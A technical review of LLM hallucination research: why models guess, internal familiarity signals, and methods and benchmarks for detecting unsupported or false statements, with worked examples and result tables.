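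He concludes that a bad incentive is a possible but unproven cause of fabrication. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that supplies citations more often when asked will supply more fake ones. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

### Could a model avoid guessing altogether?

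Other researchers object that the argument is too optimistic. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that tests reward guessing, but argues that they only amplify a baseline rate of hallucination that fundamental limits and imperfect data make unavoidable. OpenAI replies that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

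That proves the point in principle, but few people would want to use such a system. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration wouldn't be enough for a model to avoid hallucination. In their analysis, hallucination depends instead on "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, and more training data alone doesn't fix this.

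Following Kalai and Vempala's earlier work, their proof assumes that true statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, and that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If only one unseen statement in a million is true and the model can't tell which, nearly everything new it produces will be false. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but poor for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The result also doesn't rule out abstaining, because "I don't know" can be in the training data. A model could therefore avoid errors by abstaining whenever it would otherwise have to invent an arbitrary fact, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

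Search makes a bigger difference. OpenAI describes its analysis as covering models that can search, and the general bound does hold for them. But the bound gives no useful number, because it depends on how well the model can tell true statements from false ones. Once a search has added the obituary to the prompt, the model no longer has to guess the birthday, and the number of facts that appear only once in the pretraining data no longer sets a minimum error rate. The theorem doesn't show that a searching assistant must get 20%, or any other share, of birthdays wrong.

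The argument about scoring still applies to models that can search, because some birthdays aren't online, and a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Neither half of the argument covers whether a model's answer matches the page it has found.

### What happens inside the model

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal signal that it doesn't know. There is good evidence that many models have one, at least for names. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues reported that activating an internal "unknown entity" signal makes a model refuse to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes circuits that make a Claude model refuse by default, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses that refusal. This suggests that a model can give a wrong answer when the name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal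 but the model doesn't have the fact the user asked for.

A model can also guess even when its internal computations distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports tests of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on real and invented athletes. The models wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes and almost never refused, although their activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) separated known names from unknown ones almost perfectly. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

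The signal seems to measure familiarity rather than whether a person exists, since obscure real people and invented ones scored about the same. Detectors can use such signals too, but a correlation isn't enough to establish whether they cause a model to answer or refuse.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tests this by steering Gemma-4-12B, which means adding a multiple of some direction, here the one that tracks familiarity, to the model's activations while it runs. Steering well-known names far enough toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate to 100%. Steering obscure and invented names toward "familiar" lowered it to zero, and the output passed the paper's checks for garbled text. Steering a different direction in a later layer also suppressed refusal but left the familiarity signal unchanged. This fits a sequence in which the model first computes how familiar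 a name is and a later step determines whether it refuses.

So changing the familiarity signal changes whether this model answers. The signal may not explain every ordinary refusal, though, because a large enough artificial change may have effects that natural differences don't. Among well-known names, Gemma refused more often for the less familiar ones, but familiarity didn't predict which obscure or invented names it would refuse, so something else must also affect refusals.

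The kind of question may be one such factor. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) examines 15 relations between a subject and an answer, using made-up subjects. A relation is linear if, roughly, a single fixed linear transformation turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. Models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear. Such a transformation would produce a plausible answer for any name, real or made up. However, the researchers didn't intervene on it, and they say they have no direct evidence that it causes the errors.

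### Wrong answers to questions the model could get right

Some errors occur even though the model has the knowledge it needs. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician on the Warner Bros. Records label who was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model picks Clapton.

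Tong and colleagues think that "Warner Bros. Records" fits both men but has a stronger link to Clapton in the training data. They imagine each answer as having a "key", an association that retrieves it. If $k_r$ is the key to the right answer, $k_w$ the key to the wrong one and $x$ the question, then the odds of the right answer are proportional to

$$\frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \times \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}.$$

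The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in pretraining, and the second compares how strongly the question is tied to each. A common association can therefore outweigh a rarer one even when the question rules out the common one. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't favour either key.

They tested the second part by blanking out individual keywords, replacing each one's numerical representation with an average over the model's vocabulary. This substantially changed the model's preference between the two answers, by about the same amount whether its original answer was right (0.50 in log-probability per token) or wrong (0.45). Strong associations are evidently a normal part of how models answer. A larger difference was that keywords pulled in opposite directions more often for wrong answers (19.3% of keyword pairs) than for right ones (13.7%).

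For the first part, they invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three small models on facts about them, varying how often one fact appeared. The more unequal the exposure, the more the models favored the answer that appeared more often in training. From the lowest setting to the highest, the preference score rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, and from almost zero to only 0.06 in Llama-3.2.

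This is direct evidence that frequency affects which answer a model prefers, though the size of the effect varies a lot and the researchers updated only the last four blocks of each network. It doesn't show how many everyday errors arise this way. Penalising errors may not help much with those that do, since a model that is 90% sure of Clapton should still answer at $t = 0.75$.

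## How can a response be checked against its source?

Checking a response against its source is simpler than checking whether it's true, because the result depends only on the conversation and the source. A detector is any method that labels a response, or part of one, as supported or unsupported. Early detectors compared words, while later ones compared meanings. Recent ones often check one claim at a time or use another language model to do the whole check.

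### Shared words, entailment and questions

The simplest detector counts how many of a reply's words also appear in the source. This method can miss errors and flag replies that the source supports. In the surfing conversation, the source contains ten of the eleven words in the wizard's claim that "waves suitable for surfing are primarily found in the Pacific ocean", and the other word, "Pacific", is the error. A reply such as "You can surf inland too" follows from the source, which also mentions lakes and rivers, but shares only the word "can" with it.

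An entailment classifier compares the meanings of the source and the response. Developers train a language model on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first entails the second. MNLI is a well-known general collection of such pairs. Dziri and colleagues built a dialogue collection, FaithCritic, from the replies that workers had labelled and corrected for their FaithDial project. It has about 14,000 ungrounded original replies and 20,000 grounded ones, including the corrected versions.

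RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, classified 71.6% of BEGIN examples correctly after training on FaithCritic, without training on any BEGIN examples. This was the best result on BEGIN in 2022. The same model scored 61.1% when trained on MNLI instead. Training on contradictions between dialogue turns gave less than 60%, perhaps because an invented detail, such as a cove near the speaker's home, usually doesn't contradict anything.

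Q², which Honovich and colleagues introduced in 2021, checks a reply by turning it into questions. If the reply is "The museum opened in 1931", one program picks out "1931" and writes the question "When did the museum open?" Another program looks for the answer in the source. If it also finds 1931, that part of the reply passes. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so one version of Q² uses an entailment model to compare them.

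Dziri and colleagues used all three methods, along with human raters, on replies from T5 models with different training:

| Training data | Word overlap with source | Q² score | Flagged by FaithCritic | Hallucinated, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 61.7 | 75.2 | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | 59.2 | 79.5 | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| FaithDial, plus practice at telling faithful replies from altered ones | 55.8 | 80.9 | 1.4% | 19.9% |

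Raters found less than half as many hallucinations after training on FaithDial, but word overlap fell, which would suggest that the replies had become less faithful. Q² rose by only about four points. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the metric is poor at detecting partial hallucinations. This is plausible, since a reply with three supported details and one invented detail still produces three matching answers.

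FaithCritic ranked the models correctly but missed most of the remaining hallucinations. Many of its positive examples were replies that FaithDial's workers had rewritten, so it may have partly learned to recognise the workers' style, which a model trained on the same rewrites would copy. When the FaithDial-trained T5 answered Topical-Chat conversations, FaithCritic flagged 59.3% of replies as hallucinated, while raters flagged only 41.0%. It seems usable for ranking similar models, but not for estimating how often they hallucinate.

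### One claim at a time

A detector that gives the whole reply a single score can rate it highly when most, but not all, of it is supported. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) avoid this by splitting a reply into claims and checking each separately. Both measure truth more than faithfulness because they retrieve their own evidence (FActScore from Wikipedia, SAFE through web search), but the same procedure works with a fixed source.

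Suppose someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether there are any waves outside the ocean. The source, a Wikipedia sentence about surfable waves, mentions lakes and standing waves in rivers. An agent replies, "Yes, you can also surf on lakes and rivers. Rivers have standing waves, and there are no sharks in them."

A checker first splits the response into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "them" with "rivers". The checker then compares each claim with the source.

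| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Some lakes have waves suitable for surfing. | Yes |
| Some rivers have waves suitable for surfing. | Yes |
| Some rivers have standing waves. | Yes |
| There are no sharks in rivers. | No, it doesn't mention sharks |

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Three of the four claims pass, so the reply scores 75%, but it's ungrounded under the strict definition of faithfulness. Half of the second sentence is unsupported, and that half is the part this person cares about. It's also false, since bull sharks swim up rivers. If the reply were only scored as a whole, this problem could easily go unnoticed, and even a low score wouldn't show where it was.

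The 75% score depends on how the program splits the reply. If it merges the two claims about rivers and waves, the score falls to 67%, although the reply hasn't changed. A long reply with many trivial supported claims can also score well despite one serious error. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat the splitting as part of the detector.

Splitting text into smaller claims may matter less for strong detectors. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on the original claims from 12 test sets and on versions that GPT-4.1 had split further. No average score changed by more than 0.6 points, and rewriting the claims to stand alone made even less difference. However, the detectors were already receiving individual claims, which left little to split, so the result doesn't show that a detector can check a long reply all at once.

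### Small checkers and large judges

Checking every claim with a large language model gets expensive, so researchers have trained smaller models solely for this task. AlignScore has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters but was trained on only 35,000 examples, written with the help of a larger model.

FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters, also explains its verdicts. To train it, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label claims and write explanations. They threw out examples with the wrong label and those whose explanation didn't make the right label more predictable, and kept the remaining examples varied. In further training, they rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

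The table below gives each detector's average over the 12 sets. Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, recall is the share of errors that are flagged, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2, with a prompt | 86.1 | $15.30 |
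| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, with a prompt | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1, with a prompt | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | not given |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before it was made into FaithLens | 56.3 | not given |

FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. Earlier researchers judged 9.1% of the examples in the original test sets ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but some errors surely remain. The difference in cost is much more convincing. The comparison dates from December 2025, so it leaves out this year's language models.

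It also provides little evidence about conversation, because the test sets drawn from dialogue contain summaries of meetings and interviews, not replies. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on actual dialogue replies from the HaluEval collection. A trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.97 on question answering and 0.96 on summaries but only 0.82 on dialogue, where replies were shorter and less explicit and shared fewer words with the source.

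Even those scores may overstate how well the classifier checks a response against its source. When the researchers removed the source and ran the same classifier again, its overall F1 fell only from 0.91 to 0.82, and on question answering it fell by about 1%. The classifier can't be relying on the source much for question answering, though the researchers take the drop as confirmation that it uses the source. HaluEval's creators had a language model write the wrong answers on purpose, and such answers may have features that let a classifier detect them without the source.

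Span-level detectors mark the unsupported words in a response, and are common for agents that answer from retrieved pages. A model reads the pages and the answer together and labels each token in the answer as supported or not, and a run of unsupported tokens forms a span. LettuceDetect, which works this way, was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the spans that conflict with the retrieved text or have no basis in it. In the surfing reply, a good span detector would highlight the words about sharks. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a web tool that highlights such spans and compares detectors side by side.

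The most flexible option is to use a large language model as a judge. For *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave the judge the source, the conversation and the reply, and asked, yes or no, whether any of the reply contradicts the source or can't be verified from the source and the conversation. In a longer version, they also asked it to identify the faulty part and explain the fault. Some judges fetch their own evidence. The judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), for example, reads the works a reply cites.

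Models used as judges make systematic errors. In *CogniBench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted true statements that were absent from the source, and sometimes flagged reasonable conclusions that the source justified. They added examples of both mistakes to the prompt, ran it five times and took the majority verdict. Weaker judges can fail more crudely. When Luo and colleagues showed the small model Vicuna-7B two replies and asked which was hallucinated, it nearly always chose the first, so it was right 97.6% of the time when the hallucinated reply came first and 4.6% when it came second. GPT-4 scored 90.6% and 85.9%.

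### What a conversation adds

Most of these methods work best on statements that make sense on their own, and conversational replies often don't. Pronouns are the easiest problem to fix, since a program can replace them using earlier turns, though a wrong replacement can make a supported reply fail. A plain entailment classifier may flag small talk such as "That sounds like fun!" as unsupported. A claim splitter finds nothing to check in the same reply, so the score is zero out of zero and the developer has to decide how to interpret it.

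A claim splitter would normally drop questions, but a question can imply a claim. If an agent asks "Have you tried the café on the roof?", the user will reasonably conclude that there is one, even if the source mentions no café.

Opinions and inferences are harder. Suppose that an agent reads a shop's age rules and remarks that they help keep its products away from underage customers. The rules don't state this, but it's a fair conclusion. Tang and colleagues borrowed from the law of evidence to set three standards for such statements, each stricter than the last:

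- A *rational* statement is reasonable to believe, even without direct evidence. They suggest this for fictional characters.
- A *grounded* one can also be logically drawn from the source, which they suggest as the minimum for assistants.
- An *unequivocal* one leaves no other reasonable interpretation, which is what they want from a medical or legal system.

In one set of conversations that language models wrote around a source, opinions and inferences grew from 15% of all statements in the first turns to 50% by the last. Human labellers found that 13.9% of the factual statements were invented. Opinions and inferences fell short of the standard for being grounded 4.6 times as often. Existing detectors also did worse on them, with F1 31% lower. A detector tested only on first replies will therefore look better than it would later in a conversation.

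Agents can also build on their own mistakes. In an example from *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026), a user asks whether the agent has heard of Chen Li of Harvard, who is fictional. The agent replies that he is a renowned professor of bioengineering, and in later turns it adds that he has developed new biomaterials. Because the later replies are consistent with the first, a detector that treats the conversation as evidence, as Luo and colleagues' prompt does, can count the first invention as support for the next. To address this, the judge prompt in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tells the judge to identify the earliest turn that contains a hallucination and mark any later errors that follow from it as "propagation". It also lets the judge answer "uncertain".

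### Tests on whole dialogues

HalluDial is the larger of two test collections made for conversation. Luo and colleagues had five language models reply to conversations from FaithDial, and GPT-4 labelled 23.6% of the 91,785 replies as hallucinated. They also had GPT-4 write about 37,000 hallucinated replies. They trained a judge, HalluJudge, on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

HalluJudge had the best overall macro-F1, at 84.9, compared with 80.2 for the best version of GPT-4. But this average hides a huge difference. On the deliberate errors HalluJudge scored 98.1 and GPT-4 80.5, while on the natural ones HalluJudge scored 58.6 and GPT-4 72.2. (GPT-4 had some advantage on the natural errors, since another version of it had supplied the labels.)

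The published figures also make it possible to work out how many natural errors HalluJudge caught. Let $r$ be the share of hallucinated replies it flagged and $q$ the share of the others it passed. Its average recall was 58.3% and its accuracy 79.4%, so

$$\frac{r+q}{2} = 0.583, \qquad 0.236\,r + 0.764\,q = 0.794,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.18$. HalluJudge therefore missed about four in five of the errors that GPT-4 had labelled. A program that passed every reply would have had an accuracy of 76%.

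Luo and colleagues later used HalluJudge to measure how often models hallucinate, and concluded that most hallucinate fairly rarely when given good source material. For the five models that GPT-4 had also checked, the average hallucination rate according to HalluJudge was 6.0%, about a quarter of the rate according to GPT-4. GPT-4 may have been too strict, but much of the reassuring result probably comes from using HalluJudge as the judge.

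Rates also depend on whether researchers count replies or conversations. HalluJudge flagged 2.5% of GPT-4o's replies but 10.8% of its conversations, because a conversation counts as hallucinated if it contains one bad reply. If errors occur independently at rate $p$ over $n$ turns, the expected share of conversations with at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. For HalluDial's average of 4.48 turns, this is also 10.8%. These results therefore show no sign that one error leads to another, though a judge that misses most natural errors might not detect it.

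*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses human labels instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated its 1,103 conversations by talking to themselves, covering general knowledge, tasks such as booking, small talk and maths problems. Researchers in linguistics and language processing labelled 43.2% as hallucinated. Their categories are false statements, reasoning errors, incoherence, irrelevance and overreliance, which means accepting a mistaken premise, as the agent did with Chen Li. Many of these labels concern truth or logic, so DiaHalu tests more than whether a source supports the response.

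GPT-4 was the best of the detectors tested first, with an F1 of 50.1. Of the conversations it flagged, 75% did contain ungrounded responses, but it found only 38% of all such conversations. Asking it to reason step by step raised its F1 to 53.3. A program that flagged every conversation would get 60.3, because it would never miss an ungrounded response. GPT-4 is still the more useful detector, so F1 alone is a poor guide here.

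More recent work on DiaHalu has made little further progress. Rathore and colleagues represented each conversation as a network, with links between neighbouring turns and between turns that mention the same person or thing. Their best version was 62% accurate, compared with about 57% for labelling every conversation free of hallucinations.

With retrieved text as its source, FaithCritic had an F1 of 42.4 on the general-knowledge conversations, almost exactly what Chen and colleagues report for random guessing (42.3). But the two scores can't be based on the same set of items. FaithCritic's recall was 84.5% and its precision was 28%. If it had been scored on the 371 conversations, 172 of which were bad, that recall would have meant a precision of at least 42%. Chen and colleagues may have scored it on individual replies or on a different sample.

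### Why scores from different tests don't compare

FaithLens scored 86.4 and AlignScore 75.6 when Si and colleagues tested both on the same examples. That difference is better evidence of progress than the one between FaithLens's 86.4 and FaithCritic's 71.6% on BEGIN three years earlier, because those two results come from different texts, labels and scoring.

Belikova and Rykov express the problem as a formula. The score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ is

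$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_B\big(\Pi(d(x,y,E)),\,\ell\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the reply, $E$ the evidence and $\ell$ the correct label. $\Pi$ converts the detector's output into the benchmark's units, for example by turning marked words into a verdict on the whole reply. The metric $\mu_B$ compares the result with the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the benchmark's examples. A different benchmark can change everything in this formula except the detector. HalluJudge's scores on deliberate and natural errors, 98.1 and 58.6, show how much the choice of examples alone can matter.

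The units and the metric matter just as much. When Belikova and Rykov score one prediction against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, the score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00.

In the surfing reply, for example, a person might mark "there are no sharks in them" as unsupported, while a detector marks only "no sharks". The detector would then have found 9 of the 27 characters the person marked.

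| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The two spans must match exactly | 0 |
| Shared characters, divided by all characters that either one marked | 0.33 |
| F1 over characters | 0.50 |
| The detector's span must lie inside the person's | 1.00 |
| Both must flag the same sentence | 1.00 |

People disagree about these boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a collection that keeps every annotator's markings, about 11 per example. Among pairs of annotators who both marked something but marked it differently, 22.3% had marked the same places, with one annotator's spans inside the other's, as with "no sharks".

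They then scored each annotator against the others, as if that annotator were a detector. When the correct answer was what most of the others had marked, annotators averaged an F1 of only 0.288 with exact matching and 0.653 with F1 over characters. When it was everything that *any* of the others had marked, the exact-match average fell to 0.071. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.3 could therefore be about as good as a person, but the score alone wouldn't show this.

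Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving metric that gives full credit for any span inside a region marked as unsupported. Under this metric, people's average score rose from 0.410 to 0.750 when the marked regions became broader. However, a detector could exploit the metric by marking a single character in each region, which would score 1.00 while finding about 3% of the unsupported text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

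## Can an unsupported statement be caught without a source?

An unsupported statement can often be caught without a source if it is also false and the model has low confidence in it. When an agent answers from what it learned in training, there is no document to compare the answer with, so a detector has to rely on signs of unreliability in the model's output or internal computations. These signs help to estimate whether an answer is wrong, but they can't establish whether a particular text supports it. If a model has learned that the harbour museum has a rooftop café and consistently includes this in its answers, such a detector will probably not flag the statement, even though the old leaflet doesn't mention a café.

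The methods fall into three families, which differ in what a developer needs and what they cost.

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing repeated answers | Only the text | Often 10 to 20 more responses, plus the comparisons |
| Using token probabilities | The probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step | Very little per response, but some detectors need training for each model |
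| Probing hidden states | The model's internal numbers, and answers labelled right or wrong | Very little per response once the probe is trained |

Most of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer each time, while guesses tend to vary, like DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a detector. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage on each of 238 subjects, mostly people, and then 20 more passages on the same subject with more randomness. The extra passages stand in for a source. In the best version, a language model decides whether each extra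 passage supports a given sentence from the first one. The warning score for sentence $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

where $N$ is the number of extra passages and $x_i^n$ is 0 if passage $n$ supports the sentence and 1 if it doesn't. If 14 of the 20 passages don't support it, the score is 0.7.

People judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong, so picking out the accurate ones is the fairer test of a detector. A random ranking would average 27% precision across all possible cut-offs. Scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 54% at best, and SelfCheckGPT reached 67%.

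Comparing each of 1,908 sentences with 20 extra passages takes over 38,000 calls to a language model. Four extra passages were nearly as good, with a correlation of 0.76 between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages and people's scores, compared with 0.78 for 20. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the extra passages with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86, so a source is still better if one is available.

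One difficulty with measuring variation is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. They then calculate the entropy over the groups:

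$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer falls in that group. The standard version calculates this probability from the token probabilities of the answers. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs only the text, and it performs about as well.

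Suppose someone asks an agent when the harbour museum opened, and the agent doesn't have the leaflet. Of ten sampled answers, five mean 1931, three mean 1913 and two mean 1950. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If all ten answers are 1931, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. But if all ten are 1913, the entropy is also 0, and the answer is wrong. The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on which group, if any, is correct.

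In 2024, semantic entropy clearly outperformed two alternatives. Its average AUROC was 0.790 across five sets of questions and six open models of the time, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Entropy over the exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The results therefore cover answers from memory.

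The grouping can also cause false alarms. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a LLaMA 2 model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The program put the two answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Longer responses take more work to check, because a model might mention someone's family in one sample and their career in the next without being unsure of either. Farquhar and colleagues had a model extract the claims from biographies written by GPT-4 and write questions that each claim could answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question.

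### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method would miss errors that a model makes every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each wrong answer from four open models, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia.

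| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy is almost guaranteed to fail here, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. It can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary and so look more suspicious than the errors. The other methods also get worse, which is more worrying because none of them depends on variation between answers.

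Self-consistent errors don't seem to go away as models grow. On the science questions, Qwen and Llama models with more parameters made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors. The largest of those models had 72 billion parameters and came out in 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models.

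A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Tong and colleagues use competing associations to explain how a model can pick Eric Clapton when the clues point to Rod Stewart. To catch such confident errors, they remove the keyword in the question that most affects the model's choice between the two candidate answers, then have the model answer again. If the first answer was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often shifts the model to the right one, whereas if it was right, the model more often ends up undecided. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where the model had the necessary facts. But it needs two candidate answers, which a normal conversation doesn't supply.

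### Using token probabilities

Manakul and colleagues explain the idea behind these detectors with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it has little information and spreads the probability over many professions, so whichever it picks is likely to be wrong. A token's probability also falls when the sentence has several good continuations, which is one reason a simple average works poorly.

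*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) detects hallucinations from how token probabilities change over a response. For each token, the detector takes the log-probabilities of that token and the most likely alternatives, 20 numbers in all. It adds five summaries, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes these values in sequence, without receiving the words themselves, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

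The order of the numbers matters a lot. On a collection of existing test sets covering unsupported statements, false statements and reasoning mistakes, HALT had a macro-F1 of 67.0, while the best classifier that used only summary statistics for the whole response reached 43.0. The span detector LettuceDetect scored 64.0 overall, but did better than HALT on question answering and data description, which resemble the tasks it was trained for. HALT scored only 60.2 on chat responses.

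HALT needs one response where SelfCheckGPT needs 21, but isn't always as accurate. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a passage (CoQA and SQuAD) and on news summaries (XSUM). Shapiro and colleagues took the SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy scores from another paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
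| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Each HALT detector works for only one model. When Shapiro and colleagues tested the Llama detector on probabilities from Qwen 2.5, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not much above the 0.507 of random guessing. Training a new detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

Their main test also differs from ordinary use because other systems wrote most of the responses. The researchers ran each response through Llama and recorded the probability Llama assigned to every token. A high warning score in this test means the response was unlikely under Llama, but it may have been likely under the model that wrote it.

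### Probing hidden states

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer of a model computes for one token. In Llama 3 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on hidden states from answers labelled right or wrong. The simplest kind computes

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, often at the last token of the answer, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. After that, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a response. The developer does need access to the hidden states, which companies with closed models generally don't provide.

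In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) combine hidden states from many layers and report AUROCs above 0.98 on two English question sets, but neither score shows that the probe would catch a model's own mistakes. For one set, they took the right answers from the answer key and the wrong ones from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing Gemma's text from the answer key's. The other set, HaluEval, uses deliberately wrong answers.

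A probe can also easily learn something about the question instead of the answer. If a model usually gets obscure chemistry questions wrong, a probe can score well just by recognising those questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) examines this problem and finds that a method based on the model's confidence beat a hidden-state probe on unfamiliar kinds of question.

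### Do probes transfer?

Results conflict on how well detectors work on new topics. When Tan and colleagues moved a probe between science and trivia questions, its average AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 on errors that vary, and from 0.81 to 0.75 on errors that repeat. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), however, both simple probes and the best published detectors fell to nearly random performance outside their training data, even between question-answering tasks with a similar structure. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests classifiers built on individual neurons across six fields of knowledge and five models, in all 180 combinations of model, training field and test field. The classifiers did consistently worse in a new field, apparently because different neurons are associated with errors in different fields.

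Changing the prompt style harms probe performance less. In *HACK* (2025), probes trained on errors from one prompt style came within 5% of probes trained on the style being tested. This is an easier test than a new subject, because in every error the model answered wrongly despite having the knowledge. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much the new data differs from the training data. Science and trivia questions with short answers have a lot in common, so a probe that works on both could still fail on medical advice.

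To test other languages, Alvi and colleagues translated their questions and answers from English. With Mistral 7B on HaluEval, the AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. Their paper is unclear about whether they trained a new detector for each language, so the drop might reflect how little Amharic the model had learned rather than the detector's failure to transfer.

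In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on English answers and tested them on Arabic ones, and the reverse. The detectors used hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities. Scores were modest even when training and testing used the same language. In English, the highest score was 0.83, for the multilingual model Aya, and the next highest was 0.72. Switching languages lowered the scores of all six models, although multilingual models generally lost less than those built mainly for Arabic.

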